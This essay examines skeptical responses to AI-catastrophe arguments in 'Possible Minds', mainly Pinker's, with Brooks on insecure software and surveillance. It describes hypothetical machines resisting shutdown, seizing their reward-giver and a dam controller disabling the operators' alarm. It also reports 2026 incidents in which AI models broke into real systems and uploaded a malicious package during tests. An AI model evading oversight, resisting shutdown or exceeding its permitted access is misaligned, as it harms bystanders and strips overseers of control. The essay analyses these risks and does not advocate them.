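# Skeptical essays on AI catastrophe in John Brockman's "Possible Minds": Pinker, Brooks, Dennett and Deutsch

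## The book and the case for AI catastrophe that the essays answer

The literary agent John Brockman collected twenty-five essays on artificial intelligence by physicists, computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and historians in *Possible Minds*, which Penguin Press published on 19 February 2019. The book's starting point is *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, and much of the collection is about whether AI could end in catastrophe.

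Some contributors think AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. They worry about superintelligence, a machine that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They also worry about the likely step before it, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do most intellectual work people can do. Other contributors, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the physicist David Deutsch, reject this warning, often for conflicting reasons.

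### Brockman's project

Brockman describes in his introduction how the book began. The introduction is available in Epstein Exposed's *Deep Thinking* (2025), an online copy of the advance manuscript under the book's working title, whose wording may differ in places from the printed book. The composer John Cage had handed Brockman Wiener's *Cybernetics* in the 1960s, but he didn't read *The Human Use of Human Beings* until the spring of 2016, when it struck him as a description of the present. That September he met some of the future contributors at a hotel in Washington, Connecticut. Later there were dinners in London and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a public event at London's City Hall.

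Brockman asked the essayists to consider Wallace Stevens's poem "Thirteen Ways of Looking at a Blackbird" and the parable of the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant and disagree about what it is. A newspaper review, Edge's *Possible Minds* (2019), describes the commission as a request to riff on Wiener's book, but Brockman says he let each writer decide whether to mention Wiener.

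Reviewers mostly saw the danger of AI as the book's common subject. According to the *Publishers Weekly* review that Brockman reprints on the book's web page, the contributors agree that the question is what dangers AI might present, but give different answers. Evan Selinger, in *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, wrote that the difficulty of controlling AI is central to a great many of the essays.

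### Wiener's argument

Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication through feedback in machines, animals and societies. A thermostat is a simple example. It compares a room's temperature with a setting, and the difference switches the furnace on or off. Such a device has a purpose in a physical sense, without having a mind or soul. Wiener came to the idea through wartime work on anti-aircraft guns. The physicist Seth Lloyd recounts in his essay that Wiener built models to extrapolate an aeroplane's path from its past movements, which reflected the pilot's habits, so the models were in effect predicting the pilot's behaviour.

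Wiener then applied the idea to society. He argued that decision-makers learn how people are faring through laws, customs, newspapers and institutions, and that a society that blocks these channels loses the means to correct itself. This led to his most immediate fear in 1950, that one group of people would use machines, which he thought "helpless by themselves", to control the rest.

He also wrote that a machine that learns, like the djinnee in the bottle, would "in no way be obliged" to decide as we should have decided, or in a way we could accept. He developed the point ten years later in *Science*. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) described a program that played checkers by giving numerical weights to such things as pieces won and freedom of movement. Between games it reviewed the record and adjusted the weights to fit the games that had ended in victory.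 After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

Wiener drew two lessons. The first was that machines may act so fast that people don't understand what they are doing in time to know they should turn them off. The second was that a machine can work properly and still do harm because its makers gave it the wrong goal. He imagined a bottle factory set to maximise output, which bankrupts its owner by making far more bottles than he can sell, and a machine that learns war from war games and wins on points at the cost of national survival.

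Both sides in *Possible Minds* can therefore cite Norbert Wiener for support. The worried contributors quote his passage on the djinnee, while the skeptics tend to quote his fears about what people do with machines. Pinker also cites his trust in open societies to correct themselves.

### The case in five premises

Three essays carry most of the case for catastrophe. Their authors are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook; Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to build Skype and now funds research on existential risk; and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks. None of them sets the argument out as a numbered list, but together they rely on five premises:

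1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. It may come soon, within decades.
3. Its goals may differ from what people want.
4. Most goals would give it reasons to seek resources and to resist being shut down.
5. People could not then stop it.

If all five claims hold, humanity could lose control of its future within the lifetime of people now living. The claim about timing matters less than the others, because without it the danger remains but is no longer urgent.

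**Possibility.** Tegmark sees intelligence as information processing carried out by matter, and no law of physics forbids arrangements of matter that do it better than brains. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, reaches a similar view in his essay because neuroscientists have never needed anything beyond ordinary physical events to explain what minds do. As a warning, Russell recalls that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from the atom as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story is good evidence that eminent people can be wrong about what is impossible, but it doesn't show how hard superintelligence is to build.

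Tegmark cites a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The respondents thought it more likely than not that AI would reach overall human ability by 2040–50, and put the chance at 90 per cent by 2075. They gave superintelligence a 10 per cent chance of following within two years and a 75 per cent chance of following within thirty. Russell does not want the case to rest on such dates. He writes that nobody would call it too soon to worry if astronomers found an asteroid due to strike in 2067, because the time a remedy takes matters as well as the time remaining.

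Russell's essay centres on the goals people give machines. He argues that AI researchers have built machines that achieve objectives but have given little thought to where the objectives come from. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he got exactly that. A machine that optimises will push anything its objective leaves out to an extreme value if doing so helps achieve the objective. A machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible might experiment on the whole human population, and one told to make the oceans less acidic might use up the oxygen in the atmosphere. Researchers use the term "value-alignment problem" for the difficulty of getting a machine to pursue what people want and not merely its stated goal.

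The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. It is a reply to the objection that a machine clever enough to do such things would be clever enough to see that it should not. Russell makes essentially this argument using chess. Nobody could work out from the board and pieces alone that the aim is checkmate, since the same set is used for suicide chess, in which players try to lose their pieces. Similarly, he argues, no amount of intelligence applied to the facts will yield the right goal. The thesis removes a reason for expecting a superintelligence to be kind, but it does not establish how likely engineers are to give it a bad goal.

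**Resources and shutdown.** Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Russell takes the point from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. A machine that has been switched off cannot achieve its objective, whatever that objective is, so a sufficiently capable machine will act to disable the switch even if it has no survival instinct. In Russell's second case, a person periodically gives a machine a reward, and the machine's task is to collect as much reward as it can. Its best plan is to take control of the person and force them to give it rewards.

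Tallinn explains why a machine's search for resources could kill bystanders. People die within minutes if the temperature, pressure or oxygen around them changes much, but a silicon machine has no such needs. He expects a superintelligence to care about efficient computation, which a much colder Earth might suit better. He therefore calls superintelligence an environmental risk, and he regards debates about unemployment or biased software as parochial by comparison.

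Russell answers the suggestion that we could simply switch the machine off by comparing it to saying there is no danger of losing to a champion Go program because one only has to make the right moves. Tegmark argues more abstractly, defining intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. It follows that a superintelligence is better at accomplishing its goals than we are at accomplishing ours, and will prevail. "The real risk with AGI isn't malice but competence," he writes, and he compares us to ants whose hill lies where somebody means to build a dam. The inference is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the definition. Someone who doubts that any machine could be that good at everything at once, including getting its way against billions of people who control the factories and power stations, will doubt that a superintelligence in Tegmark's sense can exist.

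Tallinn reaches the same conclusion by analogy with evolution. He warns of "a runaway process that will likely kill everyone", but says less about how it would unfold than about a precedent. Evolution, a blind process, produced a better planner than itself, and it has lost control of its creation now that human decisions shape the planet more than natural selection does. Engineers, unlike evolution, can look ahead and try to keep control. Tallinn grants that we are smarter than evolution but asks whether we are smart enough. His argument from a survey is weaker. In the survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers rated the risks of advanced AI an important problem or among the most important in their field. He likens this to learning, on a plane about to take off, that 40 per cent of experts believe there is a bomb on board, but researchers can rate a problem important without believing anything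 so dire.

### What the worried contributors propose

None of the three asks for AI research to end. Tegmark wants what he calls safety engineering, and he compares it to NASA's preparation for the Moon landings. NASA went systematically through everything that could go wrong with putting astronauts on top of a rocket full of fuel, and nobody called that scaremongering. The comparison is a fair defence of planning for failure, which makes sense even for someone who thinks failure is improbable.

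Russell's more specific remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. He illustrates it with a game between Harriet, a human, and Robby, a robot. Harriet likes paper clips and staples, and her satisfaction with *p* clips and *s* staples is θ*p* + (1 − θ)*s*, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that she knows and Robby does not. Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. Harriet first makes two clips, two staples, or one of each, while Robby watches. Robby then makes ninety clips, ninety staples, or fifty of each. If Harriet followed her preference and made two staples, Robby would conclude that she likes staples and make ninety, which are worth 0.51 × 90 = 45.9 to her. She does better to teach Robby that her preference is slight by making one of each, because Robby then makes fifty of each, which are worth 50.

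The same uncertainty gives the robot a reason to keep its off-switch working. Its whole task is to satisfy Harriet, and it can expect her to press the switch only when it is about to do something she would dislike. This incentive comes entirely from the uncertainty, so Russell's approach depends on the machine never becoming completely certain. He admits other difficulties, including that people often act against their own preferences (the loser of a chess game did not lose on purpose) and that different people's preferences conflict. Not all the worried contributors share his hope for provably beneficial machines. The historian George Dyson, who fears systems that nobody controls, calls provably "good" AI a myth.

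### Three doubts that "skeptic" runs together

A person who rejects this case may doubt that superintelligence is possible, that it is near, or that it would be dangerous. Holding one of these opinions gives no reason to hold another. Tegmark recalls that in 2014 people dismissed talk of AI risk on two incompatible grounds: that AGI was at least a century away, or that it would come sooner and was virtually guaranteed to be beneficial. Rapid progress in AI is evidence against the view that superintelligence is distant, but not against the view that it would be harmless.

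Experts disagreed widely even about when AGI would arrive. Mind Matters (2019) reported that when the writer Martin Ford asked experts for the year by which AGI would have an even chance of existing, their answers ranged from 2029 (the inventor Ray Kurzweil) to 2200 (Brooks).

The four skeptics dispute different premises. Pinker disputes that a superintelligence would have dangerous goals (3), seek power (4) or escape human control (5), and he also doubts that general intelligence is a coherent idea (1) or that it is near (2). Brooks disputes the timing (2), though his essay in the book doesn't address the argument and instead discusses harms from software already in use. Dennett accepts that such machines are possible in principle but thinks they are far off (2). He also disputes the assumption behind premises 3 and 4 that we must build machines with goals of their own, because he thinks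 we should build only tools. Deutsch considers an AGI a person because it is a program that creates explanations. He accepts that AGI is possible but disputes that it would be inherently hostile (3) or beyond the reach of human thought (5).

Kelsey Piper, who reviewed the book for Vox in *How will AI change our lives?* (2019), found this spread of opinion itself alarming. In passages quoted in Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she wrote that the experts agree on which questions matter but on almost nothing else, not even basic definitions. At best, they reminded her of "many blind men grasping at the same elephant", the parable Brockman had given them to think about. At worst, she wrote, they were walking into a deadly mistake because they did not treat their colleagues' very different expectations as a warning.

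The complaint is only partly fair to the essays. Deutsch quotes Dennett's argument that nobody could punish a robot and answers it point by point. Pinker addresses the contributors who share Wiener's darker fears. But Brockman didn't print a round of replies, and Brooks, whom Russell names and quotes as an objector, contributed an essay that never mentions superintelligence.

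## Pinker: intelligence, goals and the power of institutions

Steven Pinker has long defended the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is information processing and could run on hardware other than brains, so he has no objection in principle to intelligent machines. He doubts they would want to dominate us or be able to, and he thinks people who fear them have forgotten how societies handle dangerous technology.

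### Wiener's open society against Wiener's machines

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker finds two conflicting moral themes in Wiener's book. Wiener trusted an open society to correct itself through feedback, but he dreaded runaway technology. Pinker argues that a society with working feedback will notice a technology's effects and adjust, so anyone who trusts that feedback should worry less about the technology. He calls warnings of runaway technology "tech prophecy" and accuses those who make them of technological determinism, the view that technology, more than ideas or institutions, decides how a society develops.

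Surveillance is his main example. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum told Pinker and his fellow graduate students not to work on automatic speech recognition, because he thought its only conceivable use was government surveillance. Pinker answers such fears by comparing periods and countries. Europe burned heretics and guillotined Enlightenment thinkers when people wrote with quills, and Britain jailed Bertrand Russell for pacifism in the age of the wireless. In the twenty-first century, when people are far more connected, American comedians insult the president every night. The most technologically advanced countries score best on democracy and human rights, while many technologically backward dictatorships score worst. Pinker argues that dictators can manage without computers because dissidents must reach many people to have any influence, which makes them easy to find, and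 because a government can punish anyone who fails to inform.

These comparisons are good evidence that technology alone does not turn a free country into a repressive one. They are much weaker evidence that it does not help a government that is already repressive, because rich democracies tend to have both the best technology and the strongest legal protections. A better test is to study a single authoritarian state, as the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman did for China in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They found that local unrest led authorities to buy more facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. As Pinker would expect, institutions determined how the technology was used, but it also made those institutions harder to challenge.

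Selinger called Pinker's optimism "Pollyannaish" and accused him of caricature, since serious critics of surveillance don't depend on the extreme case of a state that reads every private message. He pointed to a report by Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union on the move from cameras that store footage to systems that watch it and alert the authorities in real time. That change bears directly on Pinker's point about informers. Human informers and human viewers of footage cost time and money, and software removes much of the cost. Selinger also doubted that rational argument would settle the matter, because the two sides in the dispute over facial recognition disagree about what a rational response would be. He favoured bans like those in San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville. But those bans are laws that an open society passed to restrain a technology, so they fit Pinker's theory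 better than Selinger allows. (Brooks takes a far darker view of surveillance than Pinker does.)

In Pinker's theory, our safety depends on the health of our institutions. In 2019 he wrote that even an American administration with "flagrantly antidemocratic impulses" lacked the will and the means to put cameras in every bar and bedroom. In *How the world left Steven Pinker behind*, McRedmond (2025) wrote that norms were being torn down and that Donald Trump had undermined the conventions of the state. If McRedmond is right, Pinker's reasoning implies that the risk from powerful technology has grown.

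Pinker's other evidence is that accidental death rates in industry, homes and transport have fallen by more than 95 per cent, and often by 99 per cent, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He credits governments and engineers, who used accident statistics to write regulations and improve designs. He finds it odd that people who warn about AI write as if none of this had happened, and as if engineers would suddenly hand control of the physical world to untested machines.

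The figures are impressive, but the method behind them depends on accidents. Engineers count the deaths, find the cause and change the design, and over several decades deaths fall. Nobody could do that after an accident that killed everyone, though the method could still protect us from one if smaller failures of the same kind came first and people learned from them.

### Intelligence and the desire for power

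Pinker argues that people who expect a superintelligence to enslave us confuse intelligence with motivation. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. In humans, reasoning comes with a drive to dominate rivals because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both, but a machine designed by engineers has no such history.

This is close to the orthogonality thesis, which the people he criticises also accept. Pinker is right to conclude that a brilliant machine need not be a tyrant, and Russell is also right that it need not be kind. They disagree about instrumental convergence. A machine that doesn't want power for its own sake could still seek it as a means to some mundane goal.

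Pinker's essay does not address that possibility. In 2022 he still described the worry as a belief that a tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, a commenter on the post *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* was saddened that Pinker had debated the subject for years without showing familiarity with instrumental convergence. The writer Phil Torres made a broader complaint about Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In a passage reproduced in *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, Torres accused him of attacking "a small village of straw men" and ignoring the best arguments for concern.

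Still, instrumental convergence proves less than its defenders sometimes suggest. A machine will seek power as a means to its goal only if more resources would help it achieve that goal and it plans far enough ahead to see the benefit. A program that translates one document, for example, gains nothing from owning a power station. The reply therefore refutes Pinker's suggestion that a drive for power has to come from something like evolution, but it doesn't establish how often real systems will have such a drive.

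### Is there such a thing as general intelligence?

Pinker next argues that intelligence is a collection of devices, each holding the knowledge needed for some kind of problem. A program that simulates the climate, for example, doesn't need the knowledge that helps a person charm a mate. He rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity, of which mice have a little, people have more and a future machine will have vastly more. On his view it makes no sense to ask when AI will "exceed human-level intelligence".

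He developed the point in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published it on his blog as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) shortly before going to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy can be clever if the team wants to win and stupid if it wants to lose. There are therefore as many intelligences as goals and environments, and he expected "just better and better gadgets".

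Aaronson admitted that he could not define superintelligence, but he described a simulation of Albert Einstein that thinks a thousand times faster than the original did. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in hours and general relativity a few days later. If it could work with equally fast copies of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, the group would soon dominate intellectual life. If the computational theory of mind is true, such machines are possible in principle, and whether anyone can build them is a question for engineers.

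Pinker gave three replies:

- Einstein was not brilliant at everything. His remedy for the threat of war was a world government, and a machine that produced that advice in seconds would not seem superintelligent.
- The number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times faster barely helps. Good scientists succeed because they look in the right places.
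- Science depends on experiments, and particle accelerators and clinical trials run at their own speed.

Aaronson's answer to the second point is convincing, because the imagined machine has Einstein's talent for looking in the right places as well as extra speed. The first point shows that a single sped-up Einstein would have weaknesses, but Aaronson's example has a whole community of such minds.

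The point about experiments is much stronger, and Pinker had already made it in the 2019 essay. He wrote that people confuse AGI with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle and can calculate the future. A real system has to learn about the world one domain at a time, and reading the whole internet would not make it omniscient. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which a machine masters all of science overnight. It is less reassuring about fields where tests are quick and easy. A program can check a proof or run a piece of code in moments, and AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. A machine could also be dangerous without knowing everything, if it knew enough to outdo the people trying to stop it.

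The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander returned to the question in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026). He argues that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that nothing more philosophical is needed. He notes that tests of mental ability correlate with one another in humans, and that researchers have found a similar pattern in rats and other animals. It also appears in AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

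Pinker has a partial answer. He had told Aaronson that the general factor in human test scores is like horsepower, a meaningful measure that doesn't explain how a car moves. Successive AI models might likewise improve at many tasks together because each had more data and computing power, rather than because of a single faculty. But horsepower still helps predict which car will win a race, and the case for worry requires only that one system can become very good at many things, whatever the cause.

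### What AI could not do in 2019

Pinker also thought that people were taking the hype about AI too seriously. In his essay he described AI systems as idiot savants that worked only where inputs and outputs were well defined, huge training sets were available, success was easy to measure, the environment stayed the same and the task required no stepwise or abstract reasoning.

That description fit most systems in use when Pinker wrote it, but it is now out of date. Today's models handle a wide range of tasks, and Alexander notes that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which requires stepwise and abstract reasoning. Pinker's later remarks are also out of date. In 2022 he observed that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could imitate one. In 2023, after noticing that chatbots could not work out that a person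 alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially.

Alexander says that Pinker seemed to find further progress implausible at each stage, which is slightly unfair to the 2022 exchange. Asked whether larger models would stop making the silly errors of smaller ones, Pinker said "Perhaps, though I doubt it," and he admitted that GPT-3 had already refuted his intuitions about what such a network could do. He also said that even if larger models did avoid those errors, this would not show that they were approaching general intelligence. The failed forecasts remove one of his reasons for calm, that the danger is far off, but they do not affect his arguments about motives and institutions.

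### Could an AI gain power without our help?

Pinker says that a machine that tried to take over would be "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. It would need faster processors, electricity and robots, and people would have to provide them and put them under its control. He advises against building a malevolent computer that is always on and that nobody can tamper with.

Pinker is right that any AI now depends on an enormous human economy, but people might cooperate with it willingly. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes a story in which they do, from "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI first cures most diseases, ends poverty and sends the stock market soaring. It then covers the land with factories and solar panels, and kills everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker quotes the story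 to show how far-fetched such forecasts are, and many of its details are certainly guesses. But it does answer his objection, because people in the story help the AI gain power when it is useful and appears safe.

Pinker and Alexander were still arguing about this in November 2026, when Hollis Robbins published *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard of their exchange in the novelist's voice. According to Robbins (2026), Pinker regards AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand control over. This protection works as long as people can still cut off the supply and would notice in time that they should. Both conditions become harder to meet as businesses and governments come to rely on AI.

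The image of a brain in a vat also fits current systems badly, because many of them can act over the internet. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. That is one executive's forecast, and controlling the internet would not give an AI control of the world's factories, but an AI that breaks into computers doesn't need their owners' cooperation.

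### The dam and the value-alignment problem

Pinker's last argument about machines concerns the value-alignment problem. In one example, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town because its goal takes no account of the people who would drown. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but commits "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He says intelligence is the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and to work out what a speaker means.

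But a machine can understand an intention without adopting it. Suppose heavy rain is filling the reservoir and the controller has two options. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Action | Score for water level | Controller's estimate of the chance that people will object | Score with a penalty of 100 for flooding the town |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open the gates fully | 10 | 99% | −90 |
| Release the water slowly | 7 | 0% | 7 |

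A controller whose reward depends only on the water level will open the gates fully, because that scores 10 rather than 7. It correctly predicts that people will object, so it has not misunderstood them, but the prediction does not affect its score. A more intelligent controller might predict the objections more accurately and would still flood the town. The choice changes only when the designers include the harm in the reward, as in the last column.

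Pinker's own first argument leads to the same conclusion. If goals are separate from intelligence, a machine's intelligence cannot guarantee that it will have the goal of doing what we meant. Intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals, but a machine will balance only the goals it has.

Human supervision can help. Suppose the operators take over whenever they object and leave the water level badly off target, for a score of 2. Opening the gates fully now scores 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 10 = 2.08 on average, so the controller chooses the slow release, even though its reward still depends only on the water. Pinker trusts this kind of feedback. But if the controller can first disable the alarm that alerts the operators, opening the gates scores 10 again. Its understanding of people now makes matters worse, because the controller can use it to work out who must not be alerted.

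Pinker could fairly reply that competent engineers know floods kill people, so they wouldn't reward a dam controller for the water level alone, and they would test it on a simulated storm. He could add that today's language models usually interpret requests in context, unlike the literal-minded genie of old stories. The problem is harder when designers can't list everything that matters, or when a system learns to do whatever scores well in training and the designers mistake this for doing what they want. Whether they would discover the mistake depends on how good their tests are.

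### Testing before use

Pinker says that engineers develop AI gradually, test it before use and keep adjusting it for safety, as they do with any other technology. Events in 2026 partly support this claim but also show a weakness in it.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) says the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.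 Meta and Google confirmed similar break-ins, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

These models kept working at their tasks when they had reason to stop, and none needed a lust for domination to do so. They resemble the dam controller more than the tyrant of science fiction. In these cases, the tests themselves did the damage. Testing a capable agent is safe only if the barrier around it holds, but Pinker treats testing as a safe step that comes before a machine can affect the world.

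On the other hand, the incidents were limited, and the companies acknowledged them. In Pinker's culture of safety, people are supposed to learn from small failures like these. Some skeptics also think they call for ordinary remedies. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) discusses another case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. Korman considers the danger mundane and says the laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" is making it worse.

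Pinker can also point to Anthropic's decision to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait fourteen days before using each new one for research on AI capabilities. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic gave up some time for safety despite fierce commercial competition, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of engineers who ignore the consequences of their work.

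However, the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The decision also came after months of the kind of warning that Pinker calls prophecy. Franzen traces the autumn's alarm to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Amodei's first call to pace the frontier followed within days. If a society corrects itself through feedback, as Wiener thought, public warnings are part of that feedback, and Pinker's theory gives him less reason to dismiss them than he supposes.

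### Safety and doom

Pinker acknowledges that AI can cause harm. In 2022 he listed mass unemployment, software that sorts people unfairly and systems that deceive people, and he expected each to need its own mixture of policies and technical fixes, as falls, fires and drownings do. By 2026 he sharply distinguished this sort of safety work from predictions of extinction. That September, Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considered such debates a spectator sport, but he repeated that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous".

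Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Robbins reports that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. They differ most over how likely catastrophe is. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and Pinker, in Robbins's account, dismisses such figures as "moods with decimal points". Pinker's objection is fair, since nobody can derive these figures from a record of past extinctions. But calling a scenario preposterous also gives it a very low probability, though an unstated one, and the lack of a record is equally a problem for anyone who is sure that the chance is tiny.

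## Brooks and Dennett: computation, tools and present dangers

Rodney Brooks and Daniel Dennett both think people who fear a machine takeover fear the wrong thing, but neither shares Pinker's confidence that society can handle the real dangers. Brooks worries about insecure software and companies that profit from watching their users. Dennett worries that people will mistake powerful tools for minds and trust them too much.

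### Software without safeguards

In the advance manuscript on Epstein Exposed, Brooks begins his essay, "The Inhuman Mess Our Machines Have Gotten Us Into", by observing that the tools and metaphors of a field limit what its scientists can see outside it. He guesses that this is true of him too. Wiener's tools came from the physics of continuous quantities. They suited aiming anti-aircraft guns, and engineers still use them under the name of control theory. Today's computers are based on the work of Alan Turing, who described a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and John von Neumann, who proposed keeping a program's instructions and data in the same memory. Wiener foresaw that computers might reduce workers to cogs in large organisations. But Brooks thinks Wiener's physical view of machines kept him from seeing how complex computing would become, and he fears the result is worse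 than anything Wiener imagined.

Brooks blames two developments. The first was Moore's law, the doubling of computer power about every two years for fifty years. Programmers raced to exploit each doubling, and in their hurry they abandoned the care and certification that other engineers take for granted. The second was von Neumann's shared memory, which let attackers exploit the programmers' mistakes. In a "buffer overrun", a program sets aside space for an input but doesn't check the input's length. An attacker sends one that is too long, the excess spills into the part of memory that holds instructions, and the computer carries out whatever the attacker wrote there. Brooks compares this to a virus that injects its DNA into a cell, which then blindly follows it. He considers power grids, aircraft, banks and voting systems vulnerable, and he doesn't expect a quick fix.

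The other development is that programs now store data about their users. A simple web browser fetches a page and keeps no record of the request, but a modern one can record which pages a person asks for, build a model of that person and send it to the company that made the browser. Companies can then combine this record with purchases, social media posts and the location of a phone. Users agree to all this in contracts they don't understand, and give up rights they would never concede to another person face to face. Some governments use the same methods to suppress dissent. Pinker dismisses fears of surveillance partly because dictators suppressed dissent without computers, but this doesn't address Brooks's complaint about companies in free countries.

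Brooks wants better engineering and new laws, but he puts moral leadership first. His solution is much vaguer than his account of the problem, because he doesn't say who should provide that leadership or what they should do.

### AI as burglar and locksmith

AI has since made Brooks's security problem more urgent. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This is very close to the problem Brooks described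 in 2019, in which many organisations haven't fixed old weaknesses even though people know how to fix most of them.

AI can also help with the repairs. In formal verification, a programmer specifies exactly what a program must never do and writes a mathematical proof that it never will, which another program then checks. Verifying one small operating system kernel, seL4, took twenty person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic, which ran the project with Theorem, announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs. Some of the proofs show that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

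Buffer overruns, the flaw Brooks chose as his example, are memory errors, so proofs like these address them, and his pessimism about repairs may turn out to be excessive. But 123 libraries are a tiny part of the software that people depend on, and a proof covers only the property specified. Verification also doesn't address Brooks's other complaint, that programs secretly profile their users, because a program can do this as its owner intended and still be free of memory errors.

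### The computational metaphor

Brooks (2019) returned to the limits of metaphors in *The Cul-de-Sac of the Computational Metaphor*, a talk, separate from his essay, that Edge published in May 2019. He calls himself a materialist and accepts that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. But he doubts that an ordinary digital computer could simulate any such machine, a further claim he finds in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name. In his view, Moore's law brought so much progress that nobody was in a position to explore other ways of thinking.

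One of Brooks's examples is a coral-reef flatworm with about 2,000 neurons in its brain. By his account, biologists in the late 1950s and early 1960s transplanted brains between these worms to see whether knowledge would move with them. A literature on misplaced brains followed, and he suspects it began when a graduate student put one in the wrong way round. A brain turned by 90 degrees never worked, because its connections didn't meet the four nerve strands that run down the body. A worm with a reversed brain walked backwards for a while and then improved. With other placements, some behaviours returned quickly, some slowly and some never. Brooks thinks this looks more like growth and adaptation than like a computer running a program.

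His other example is *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, a study that treated the processor of early Apple and Atari machines as if it were a brain. The researchers used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors (Brooks says 4,000) that could run three video games, and disabled transistors much as neuroscientists study brain damage. Brooks reports that the loss of 98 of them stopped Donkey Kong while other games still ran. A careless experimenter might conclude that those transistors specialise in Donkey Kong, which no computer scientist would believe.

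The chip is an awkward example for Brooks because it is a computer. The experimenters' methods failed for lack of a computational model, so the study can't show that such models mislead people. It does show how little can be learned from damaging a system without a good theory, and the same may well be true of brains.

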